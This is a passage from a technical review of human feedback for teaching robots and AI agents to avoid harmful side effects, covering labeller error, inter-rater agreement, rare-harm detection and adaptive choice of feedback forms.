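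An agent might also learn more from a comment than from a comparison. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that one message per round could work as well as or better than 8 to 16 comparisons. At 5 seconds each, that many comparisons would take 40 to 80 seconds, so a message that took two minutes to write would save no time. But if each comparison took 44 seconds, as it did for Shankar's participants, they would take about 6 to 12 minutes, and the message would be faster.

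The *LILO* experiments used a language model instead of people to play the user. The model worked from a written description of the user's preferences, so it always had the right words available. The simulated comparisons were free of errors, which favored comparisons over comments. The advantage of comments was largest in the first few rounds and shrank as more comparisons came in. This suggests that comments are good for quickly establishing what matters, and that comparisons can supply much of the same information later. The benchmarks measured how well the final settings matched the simulated user's preferences, which in some cases included crash safety.

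### When telling works better than showing

A comment is useful only if the labeller and the learner can refer to the same things. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested this with pairs of people. In each round, the learner had 8 seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects, some of which reduced the score. Between rounds, a teacher who knew every object's value either typed messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, and others saw only the values. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

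| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help on average. These teachers had to resort to remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which were no use in the next round because the objects had moved. Robots and their owners can have the same problem. A laser beam can pass through glass, so a robot that navigates by laser may not detect the glass object its owner is complaining about.

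A later study with the same main title, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the lesson was. In the simplest version, a single property such as colour decided whether an object was good. In harder versions, a combination of properties decided it, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Messages taught the complicated rules better than demonstrations did, provided the teacher could see the properties. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

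A few demonstrated detours might be enough to teach a robot the simple rule "Keep away from glass." A person can state the rule "Keep away from glass when carrying a parcel, unless it's a closed door" in one sentence, but a robot would need to see many runs, with and without parcels, to learn it from demonstrations.

At medium difficulty, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. Three quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score. Leaving the harder task to the learner could be worthwhile when the learner is a machine whose time costs less than the labeller's, as long as the machine can draw the right conclusion. In both studies the learners were people and only points and a small bonus were at stake, so the results may not carry over fully to robots.

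### Checking the interpretation with the labeller

A system can reduce misreadings by stating its interpretation and asking the labeller to confirm it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with choices instead of comments. About 450 people chose between actions in 20 moral dilemmas, and about as many chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the system had inferred, such as how much they valued privacy. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change how strong the preference was.

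| How participants could respond | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Accuracy here means how often the system correctly predicted a choice it had not learned from. The small drop for films was not statistically significant. The answers helped most after only the first few choices, when the system had little other information.

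In every case, participants preferred the profiles that used their answers, even when the answers hadn't improved the predictions. People can agree with a description of their preferences that predicts their choices no better than one made without their answers. The owner of the vase might well say yes to "keep away from the glass" without realising that "the glass" refers to the door. Showing the owner the robot's new path would be a better check, because the owner would see that it runs closer to the vase.

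## Checking labels for error, disagreement and fatigue

Suppose a labeller watches a recording in which the delivery robot brushes against the vase, and marks the run "good". The labeller may have looked away at the wrong moment, may not mind a brush that breaks nothing, or may be tired after watching deliveries for two hours. The stored label is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Watching the recording again fixes a lapse in attention. If labellers disagree about what counts as harm, somebody has to decide whose standard the robot should follow. If labels get worse over a session, the remedy is shorter sessions or a different mix of recordings.

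### Three checks

A developer can tell these causes apart by adding a few items to the labeller's queue. Some should be items whose answers nobody disputes, such as a run that ends with the vase in pieces, and others should be items the same labeller has already judged. If the added items come at random positions, the developer can also compare accuracy early and late in the session.

| Check | Slips | Different opinion | Decline over the session |
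|---|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | Scattered errors | Few errors | Errors mostly late |
| Same item shown twice | Answer sometimes changes | Answer stays the same but differs from other people's | Answer changes mostly when the repeat comes late |
| Accuracy by position | Steady | Steady | Falls |

The repeats also give a rough estimate of how much disagreement between labellers comes from different views rather than slips. Suppose a labeller slips at random on 10% of yes-or-no answers. Two answers to the same item differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Two people with identical views who slip this often would also disagree on 18% of items. If they actually disagree on 30%, their views must differ on about 19% of items.

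A slip rate near 10% is realistic even for easy tasks. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets.

Repeats don't reveal blind spots, because a labeller can overlook the same thing twice. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw each display twice. They missed a target both times on 17.8% of displays that included a hard-to-see target, compared with 4.8% of displays with only easy ones. The known-answer items should therefore include subtle harms, such as a hairline crack in the vase.

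Some labellers hardly try. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety judgements of chatbot conversations and removed 19 of their 123 labellers, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Identical labels were suspicious there because the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. But if only 0.1% of examples are harmful, someone who marks everything "safe" without looking is right 99.9% of the time, and you can detect them only by including examples already known to be harmful.

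Questions with known answers and repeated questions are hard to use with ordinary users, who ask their own questions and have no duty to answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful judges prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, an attentive user should too, while a user who clicks at random will pick it 50% of the time. But a careful user with unusual tastes can look careless by this measure. The method also measures attention to general quality, and the stronger model's answer may be no safer.

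### Agreement beyond chance

When harms are rare, two labellers can agree on nearly everything without agreeing on a single harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each mark 10 of 1,000 runs as harmful, but they have only five of those runs in common. They agree on 990 runs, or 99%. Two people who each marked 1% of runs at random would agree on 98.02%, so kappa is 0.0098 / 0.0198, or 0.49. If the labellers had no harmful run in common, they would still agree on 98% of runs, and kappa would be just below zero.

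One pair of raters can even have higher plain agreement than another but a lower kappa. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of harm in mental health conversations with those of two people. The model agreed with one person 86.8% of the time (kappa 0.33) and with the other 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.39). According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), one common standard for strong agreement is a kappa of 0.60, and many texts recommend 0.80. But a fixed threshold means little without the harm rate.

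Reporting several measures is therefore better. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the share of exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2. Alpha extends the idea behind kappa to more labellers and to graded scales, and AC2 allows for skewed data. For rare harms, raw counts may be clearest. In the example above, 15 runs were marked as harmful by at least one labeller, and five of those by both.

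### Agreement by form of feedback

Several projects have had more than one person judge the same items. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared three people's yes-or-no labels on 392 conversations. The labellers worked from detailed written definitions, one more than 300 lines long. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful answers were on a five-point scale, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports human agreement on ten questions about hateful comments. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, all four labellers judged the same 100 items by ranking answers and by marking passages.

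| Form of feedback | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, by type of harm | Berlin and Swanda | All three agreed on 70% of conversations for nonviolent crime, 96% for harassment and 98% for hate speech |
| Graded approval | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Alpha of 0.80 |
| Graded approval | *Rating the Raters* | Alpha of 0.54 to 0.81, with 0.66 for hate speech and 0.70 for violence |
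| Ranking of two long answers | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Kappa of 0.47 |
| Critique by marking passages | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Negligible overlap |

These figures don't show that approvals are more reliable than rankings, because the tasks and measures differ. The 98% for hate speech is also less impressive than it looks, because the test set has no hate speech category and most of the right answers were presumably "no". A good overall score can also hide disagreement about the worst harms. For one of the models in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, labellers disagreed more than 20% of the time at the severe end of the scale.

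For rankings, a kappa of 0.47 means that two labellers picked the same answer about 74% of the time, if their choices split evenly. That figure could come from each labeller making random slips on 16% of pairs, or from perfectly attentive labellers who preferred different answers on about a quarter of pairs. Kappa can't distinguish between these two causes, but showing each labeller some of the pairs again can.

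Error alone doesn't explain why the marked passages barely overlap, either. Nobody asked the labellers to mark every good and bad passage, so they may have left many unmarked that they would have called bad if asked. Some also marked nearly the same words with slightly different boundaries. The researchers treat the variation as information about the range of people's preferences, which is sensible for style but riskier for harm. If one labeller in four marks a dangerous instruction, the other three may have overlooked it, and a developer who treats unmarked text as safe would then record three false labels. It would be better to show each labeller the others' marks and ask for a yes or no on each.

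Exact agreement would be a poor test for corrections and demonstrations, because two good detours round the vase can differ at every step. The developer can instead check whether each detour avoids the harm.

### Disagreements that more labels don't settle

After removing the careless labellers, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 judgements of each of 350 conversations. With that many votes, occasional slips cancel out. But the majority still differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

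The experts write the guidelines that other labellers follow, so they may have noticed more violations, or they may have had a stricter standard than the public. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that labellers' demographic backgrounds systematically predicted some of the disagreement in this dataset, which suggests that it wasn't all noise. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from labeller error, poor task design and low-quality items. A developer therefore could not have reproduced the experts' labels by hiring a hundred more people from the same crowd.

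Unclear instructions can cause disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) points out that many safety datasets have only one label for both a user's request and the chatbot's answer. If the user asks for help harassing a colleague and the chatbot refuses, one labeller may mark the exchange "unsafe" because of the request, and another "safe" because of the answer. Neither has made a mistake, and they may have the same values. Asking about the request and the answer separately would remove the problem, which a majority vote would only hide.

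Labellers can also misapply clear instructions consistently. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of their labellers disagreed with at least two of three language models given the same definitions. They found two recurring mistakes. Some labellers put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, but did not also mark it as nonviolent crime. Others reacted to surface signs, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the written criteria. Someone who makes these mistakes will probably repeat them when shown the same item again, so they would be mistaken for opinions in the repeat test. Asking labellers to explain a few of their labels would reveal these mistakes.

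### People miss more harms when harms are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage scans for targets and varied how often a target was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results.

| Scans with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, they missed 12%. The false alarm rate on the healthy scans was 20% at work and 27%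 in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful at work because they believed the patients were waiting for results. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers.

The effect occurs with emails as well as pictures. People who worked through 300 emails were more likely to fall for cyberattacks when 1% of the emails were attacks than when 5% or 20% were.

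Whether people notice a target seems to depend on how common that kind of target is, and not only on how common targets are in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Labellers who often see scuffed walls may therefore still overlook the one run in a thousand where the robot unplugs a freezer.

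#### Why it happens

Labellers might miss rare harms because they can no longer tell harmful cases from harmless ones, or because they want more evidence before they say "harmful". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found clear support for the second explanation. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. Few experiments tested rates below 1%, so the size of the effect at 0.1% is less certain.

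Telling people after each answer whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories may shift the opposite way, widening a category as clear cases become rarer. A labeller who no longer sees broken vases may then start to reject runs for scuffed walls.

Both effects make it hard to compare an old agent with a safer new one, because labellers may overlook more of the new agent's harms or judge it by a stricter standard. The developer can avoid this by mixing recordings of both agents in one queue, without showing which agent is which, so that each labeller sees the same rate of harm while judging both.

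#### What helps

Many obvious ways to help people detect rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and others tried increased detection of rare targets. That remedy added bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

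The bursts also take time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a version with ten bursts of 40 images among 1,000 ordinary ones, which adds 40% more images to judge. It also reports that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Becker and colleagues instead scattered 50 images with known targets among 250 ordinary ones. Their students found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. Recordings of broken vases might therefore help labellers spot other broken vases but not spilled coffee.

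Chen and Howe had less success when they added enough known targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read every image, for the same workload. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from other items didn't convincingly improve. Each experiment involved only seven pairs of readers. The results show that known targets aren't clearly better than a second reader, though they could still be useful.

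A developer who tests labellers on a queue with many known harms will underestimate how many they miss in ordinary work, where harms are rarer. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding their test cases slowly, but that requires a lot of material. Keeping 50 known harms at 1% of the queue takes 5,000 items, and if labellers miss 15 of the 50, the estimated miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

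Asking labellers to rank items by harm, instead of approving or rejecting each one, may reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people had to say which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. In another experiment, it came back when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target. The effect may therefore also return when labellers have to say which of the ranked items are acceptable.

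*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying people more to find rare targets can also improve detection, although rarity influenced them more than the reward did.

### Attention and distress

Classic research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, used signals that soon disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these with medical images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. A labeller who vetoes a moving robot's actions also sees signals only briefly and can miss a harm through a moment's inattention, whereas written answers stay in view until the labeller moves on.

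People's minds can still wander when they have unlimited viewing time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than they did early in a session. This is the clearest evidence on how position in a session affects labelling. The testers may have been tired, or dozens of harmless prompts may have led them to expect the next one to be harmless too. A developer could find out by giving some labellers a break and showing others a few commands known to be dangerous. If only the break helps, tiredness is probably the cause.

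Detecting a decline in accuracy takes many known harms. Suppose labellers catch 70% of harms in the first half of a session and 50% in the second. With 25 known harms in each half, chance could easily produce a gap that large, whereas 100 in each half would make the decline clear. Few labellers will see that many, so the developer has to pool results across people. Practice can also hide tiredness, because people can get better at a task even as they tire. Shankar and colleagues stopped their comparisons at 30 minutes, which limits the burden on labellers but doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

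Harmful material can also distress the people who read it, and labelling times and error rates don't measure that distress. Experts rated about a fifth of the DICES conversations as extreme. Each labeller judged all 350, so one working at the median of 120 seconds per conversation read about 70 extreme ones in under 12 hours. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US content moderators who said that their work had damaged their mental health. The cost of such damage can therefore be large and come years after the labelling, though we can't tell from a settlement how often the damage occurs.

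The best-supported remedy for the rarity of harmful items is to raise their share of the sample, but going from 1% to 50% exposes a labeller to fifty times as many for the same number of judgements. The added exposure hardly matters for videos of broken vases, but it matters a great deal for descriptions of torture. The form of feedback also matters, since a ranking can show the labeller two disturbing answers instead of one, and a correction requires reading the text closely enough to rewrite it. For such material, it makes sense to limit the number of harmful items each person sees as well as the hours they work.

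### The price of a second opinion

Suppose labellers judge 100,000 runs, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. If they miss 30% of the harmful runs and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, they flag 70 harmful runs and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1.4% of the flagged runs are harmful. A penalty function trained on those flags would learn mostly from false alarms.

A common way to reduce labeling errors is to have three people label each item and take the majority label. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

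For rare harms, the rule for combining people's answers matters as much as the number of people. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the 100,000 runs, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule for flagging a run | Harms caught | False alarms | Flagged runs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller says "harmful" | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| At least one of three does | 97 | 14,248 | 0.7% |
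| At least two of three do | 78 | 724 | 9.8% |
| All three do | 34 | 12 | 73% |

A majority vote removes most of the false alarms but catches only eight more harms than a single labeller. A developer who most wants to avoid missing harms could treat a flag from any one labeller as enough, then review the flagged runs.

Real errors are seldom independent. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too. *Errors in visual search* suggests that this depends on the target, since people miss clearly visible ones almost at random but tend to miss some hard-to-see ones repeatedly. If half of each labeller's 20% error rate comes from items that everyone gets wrong, a majority of three is right only 87% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot raise this above 90%.

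Missed harms and repeated labels both add to the labelling time. The Pong labelling took about 4.4 hours under the human-time formula. If labellers catch only 70% of harms, they have to watch 1 / 0.7 times as many items to collect the same number of examples. Having three people judge every item triples the hours, which brings the total to 4.4 × 3 / 0.7, or about 19 hours. If the three labellers miss harms independently, their majority vote catches 78% and the total is closer to 17 hours.

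Repeating only some of the labels takes much less work. In the example with 100,000 runs, the first labeller flags 5,065, and having a second person check just those adds about 5% to the work. If the two labellers make independent errors, the share of flagged runs that are harmful rises from 1.4% to 16%, although the second labeller also wrongly clears 21 of the 70 harms. The 30 harms that the first labeller missed are harder to find because they are among the 94,935 unflagged runs, and checking all of those again would nearly double the work. The developer can narrow the search by rechecking labels that a trained classifier disagrees with, as Saunders and colleagues did when they repaired their Road Runner data.

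## Choosing and mixing forms under one budget

Forms of feedback are hard to compare across studies because correcting a car's driving and ranking a chatbot's answers teach different lessons. A few experiments have used several forms to teach the same task, but most of them set the budget in queries. They show which form needs the fewest answers, but a developer still has to work out which takes the least time.

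### Rugs and puddles

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compared approvals, corrections and demonstrations as ways to teach an agent about side effects it knew nothing about. The comparison used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids.

| Task | Objective | Mild side effect (penalty 5) | Severe side effect (penalty 10) |
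|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Get a box to the goal quickly | Pushing it over one type of surface | Pushing it over another type, such as a rug |
| Driving | Reach the goal at the lowest cost | Driving fast through a puddle | Doing so with a pedestrian nearby |

The agent collected answers and trained a model to predict the penalty for each action from a few features, such as its speed and whether there was a puddle. It then planned a new route with the lowest predicted penalty that didn't worsen its task performance by more than a set allowance. The researchers set the allowance to the difference in task performance between the best plan overall and the best harmless plan. For the delivery robot, whose shortest route is 20 metres and whose only harmless route is 60 metres, the allowance would be 40 metres.

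For approvals, the agent asked about random actions in random situations. For corrections, the labeller watched a run and replaced each bad action. For demonstrations, the agent compared the labeller's actions with its own plan and marked its own action as harmful wherever the two differed, rather than imitating the labeller. For example, if the labeller walked round the left of a pillar and the agent had planned to go right, the agent marked going right as harmful.

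Corrections needed the fewest queries. Strict approval greatly reduced the penalties after about 500 queries, while lenient approval did less well because the agent got no information about mild harms. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but sometimes failed to minimise the penalties however many the agent received. They included few examples of harm and didn't cover situations the demonstrator never entered. Some demonstrated actions also exceeded the agent's allowance, so it couldn't adopt them.

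The ranking of feedback forms changed when every route to the goal caused some harm. Strict approval did worse because it gave mild and severe harms the same label, which is also why the delivery robot broke the vase when someone locked the back door. Demonstrations now did about as well as the other forms. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a person can sometimes remove unavoidable harms by rearranging the room. For example, moving the vase out of the lobby takes a minute and requires no queries.

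None of the forms worked well when the agent's records left out the relevant feature. In one test the box-pushing agent didn't record the type of surface, so it received conflicting answers about situations that looked identical to it.

#### What counts as a query

Saisubramanian and colleagues define the budget as the number of queries the agent makes or the number of answers it receives, and tested budgets of up to 7,000. One correction therefore counts the same as one approval. In the driving task, which has four directions and two speeds, a correction labels all eight possible actions in a situation, although some of those labels may be false, while an approval labels only one. Much of the advantage of corrections may come from this way of counting.

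The count also omits the time a person spends watching the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that corrections require constant oversight, which may be infeasible in many settings. They also note that an isolated action can be hard to judge, so an approval may take longer than a click suggests. The experiments could not measure human time because the feedback came from an oracle, a program supplied with the right answers.

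*MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from demonstrations, rankings, ratings and stops together, also sets its budget in samples. Each demonstration comes with 64 rankings and 256 stops in its grid worlds, but with eight of each in its lunar landing task. If a demonstration took one minute and a ranking five seconds, the rankings would take over five times as long as the demonstrations in the grid worlds, but two thirds as long in the landing task.

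### The best form depends on the labeller

The value of an answer also depends on how reliably people can give it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this with demonstrations, rankings and stops in small grid worlds. They measured reliability with β, which is higher for people who pick the better option more often.

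In simulations, demonstrations carried the most information when people were very reliable, but rankings carried more when people were unreliable. This was true even when β was the same for both. Suppose ten routes lead to the desk, and only two, the lobby and the corridor, give any information about the vase. A demonstrator who chooses almost at random takes one of those two about a fifth of the time. With a ranking, we can ask the person to rank exactly those two, so the ranking carries about five times as much information about the vase.

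The robot also needs a good estimate of the labeller's reliability, β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it. If the robot assumes β = 3, a single mistaken vote for the lobby makes it 95% sure that vases don't matter. With β = 1 it would be only 73% sure, and the next few votes could easily correct the error. Underestimating a careful labeller mostly makes the robot learn more slowly.

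To estimate β, the researchers gave people a goal and measured how well their responses served it. In a study with seven people, they deliberately made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slippery. Using each person's estimated β instead of a default of 1 improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference to what it learned from rankings, which people answered almost perfectly. The estimates helped most when the robot could choose between the two forms, because a robot that overestimates how reliable demonstrations are will also ask for more of them.

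Ghosal and colleagues fitted β for each form of feedback to 20 answers and then learned the reward from five more, so estimating β took four times as many answers as learning the reward. That could still be worthwhile if a developer used the same estimate to learn many rewards. The researchers left the time and mental burden of each query to future work.

### Choosing where and how to ask

Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, let a robot choose both the situations it asks about and the form of each question. Their method, adaptive feedback selection, repeats four steps until the budget runs out or the robot's predictions match the answers closely enough:

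1. Group situations with similar features, such as all those with a vase on a hard floor.
2. Pick situations to ask about, with more from groups where the robot's predictions were wrong.
3. Pick one form of feedback for this round of questions.
4. Retrain the model that predicts whether each action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

The robot measures how wrong it was by comparing the labels in the answers with the labels it had predicted:

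gap = Σ p(label) × ln(p(label) / q(label))

Here p is the share of actions with that label in the answers, and q is the share the robot had predicted. Suppose there are four actions at the lobby door. The robot predicted that one would cause severe harm, but the answers show that two would. The gap is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.75), or 0.14. If two other groups of situations have average gaps of 0.04 and 0.02, the robot will ask 70%, 20% and 10% of its next questions in the three groups. Every group gets at least one question.

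This measure has two weaknesses. First, it is infinite if the answers contain a label the robot had ruled out, which is common at the start because the robot assumes that everything is safe. A program therefore has to replace the zero probabilities with small numbers. Second, the measure compares only the share of each label, not which actions the labels belong to. If going forward breaks the vase but the robot expects turning left to break it, one label in four is severe harm in both the answers and the prediction. The gap is then zero, although the robot is wrong about both actions.

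#### The rule for picking a form

The robot gives every form f a score and picks the highest:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(ln t / n(f))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in form f, C(f) is the cost of an answer in that form, t is the current round number, and n(f) is how many times the person has answered in that form. The second term makes the robot try forms it has rarely used.

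Anand and colleagues calculate V(f) as the gap between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after it has retrained on those answers. A small V(f) means that the robot now predicts what the person told it, and on that reading it makes sense to divide by V(f). Their name for it, the form's information gain, is confusing because dividing by information gain would favour the forms that teach the least.

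Even so, a small remaining mismatch doesn't prove that the robot learned much. If it asks for approval of ten harmless actions that it had already classified as harmless, nothing changes, but V(f) is close to zero and the form looks excellent. When harms are rare, this could reward the robot for asking questions whose answers it already predicts correctly. The drop in mismatch from before retraining to after would measure learning more directly. V(f) also starts at zero for every form, so the program needs a way to avoid dividing by zero in the first rounds.

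The score also depends heavily on the time assigned to each form of feedback. For example, suppose that in round 20, approvals have ψ = 0.9 and V = 0.2, take 1 minute, and have been given 15 times. Corrections have ψ = 0.6 and V = 0.05, take 4 minutes, and have been given four times.

| Cost figures | Score for approval | Score for correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 minutes | 4.95 | 3.87 | Approval |
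| 1 and 2 minutes | 4.95 | 6.87 | Correction |
| 60 and 240 seconds | 0.52 | 0.92 | Correction |

The first and last rows describe the same costs in different units. Switching to seconds shrinks the first term sixtyfold but leaves the second unchanged, so the robot mostly picks whatever it has tried least. A developer who uses this rule should scale the costs so that the two terms are of similar size.

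#### Results in simulation

Anand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a city and may damage grass. In the second, it may break vases, which is a mild harm on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. In the third, it pushes a box through hazard zones and can prevent harm by wrapping the box first. The penalties were 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm, as in the earlier experiments with rugs and puddles.

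The adaptive method's penalties were as low as or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always asking in the cheapest form, always asking in the form people were most likely to answer, and choosing situations at random. When the robot stopped asking as soon as its predictions matched the answers, it needed fewer queries and incurred about the same penalties.

Avoiding harm made the robot slower, though. The table gives the average cost of completing each task with a budget of 400, where each move costs 1.

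| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Form chosen with the method of Ghosal and colleagues | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Perfect knowledge of the harms | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the city, Anand and colleagues' method raised the cost by 79%, although they conclude that it doesn't affect the task substantially. The cost for a robot that knew every harm perfectly was only 42% higher than for one with no feedback, so the learning robot was probably also avoiding some harmless squares. An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), reports a cost of 49.2 for the city and 63.0 for the vases, so these figures seem to vary with the details of the method.

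The simulations also gave the robot a table of how much effort each form of feedback requires and how likely the person is to answer. The method assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate, and the simulated person varied only in which of the safe actions they chose. The results therefore show that the robot can use the table well, but not that the table matches the time real people would spend.

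### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also had 30 people teach a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. Hitting something fragile with the toy counted as a mild harm, and hitting it with the box counted as a severe one. Participants watched simulated clips to give approvals and rankings, and moved the arm by hand to give corrections and demonstrations. After practising each form of feedback on four queries, they rated how much effort it took and how likely they would be to respond. The robot used these ratings as its costs.

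Everyone taught the robot in four ways, in varying order, during a session of about an hour.

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Perceived competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive form and situation | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Adaptive form, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Demonstrations only, adaptive situations | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Form chosen with the method of Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

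When the robot asked about situations picked at random, the average penalty was three times as high, even though it could still choose among all four forms of feedback. A developer with time for only one improvement should therefore consider improving how situations are chosen rather than adding another form.

The evidence for mixing forms is weaker. The adaptive robot did much better than the one that learned only from demonstrations, but demonstrations had also been the weakest form in the experiments with rugs and puddles, so a robot that learned only from corrections would have been a stronger baseline. The adaptive robot beat the method of Ghosal and colleagues by 1.17 points, which is less than the standard error of the adaptive robot's average (1.21), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

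The workload ratings don't separate the methods clearly either. The only significant difference was between random situations and the method of Ghosal and colleagues, though Anand and colleagues take the ratings as support for their prediction that adaptive questions reduce the burden. Among the four forms, approval was rated significantly less work than demonstration (2.11 against 2.62 on a seven-point scale), and no other pair differed significantly. That gap is small given how different the two tasks are. The ratings measure how hard the work felt, so they can't be converted into minutes.

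### Which form should come first

Anand and Saisubramanian tested each form alone and then in pairs, using simulated answers. Corrections again reduced harm with the fewest queries. Approvals needed many more, and rankings were less effective at reducing harm. Both did considerably better when combined with corrections, but replacing some weak feedback with stronger feedback should help anyway, so this doesn't show that a mixture beats corrections alone.

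Combining two similar forms of feedback helped little. Anand and Saisubramanian paired plain approval with a version in which the labeller also grades the severity of each harm, and the robot still needed very many answers to learn which harms were severe. This is another reason to ask about severity whenever the labeller rejects an action.

The order of the forms also mattered. In the box task, demonstrations followed by corrections gave lower penalties with a small budget than the reverse order. In the vase task, where the robot couldn't avoid all harm, corrections followed by demonstrations worked better. Mehta and Losey's experiments with a robot arm gave a reason to start with demonstrations, which is that corrections help little when the robot does almost everything wrong. That reason doesn't apply to a delivery robot that already knows how to reach the desk and only has to learn what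 to avoid on the way.

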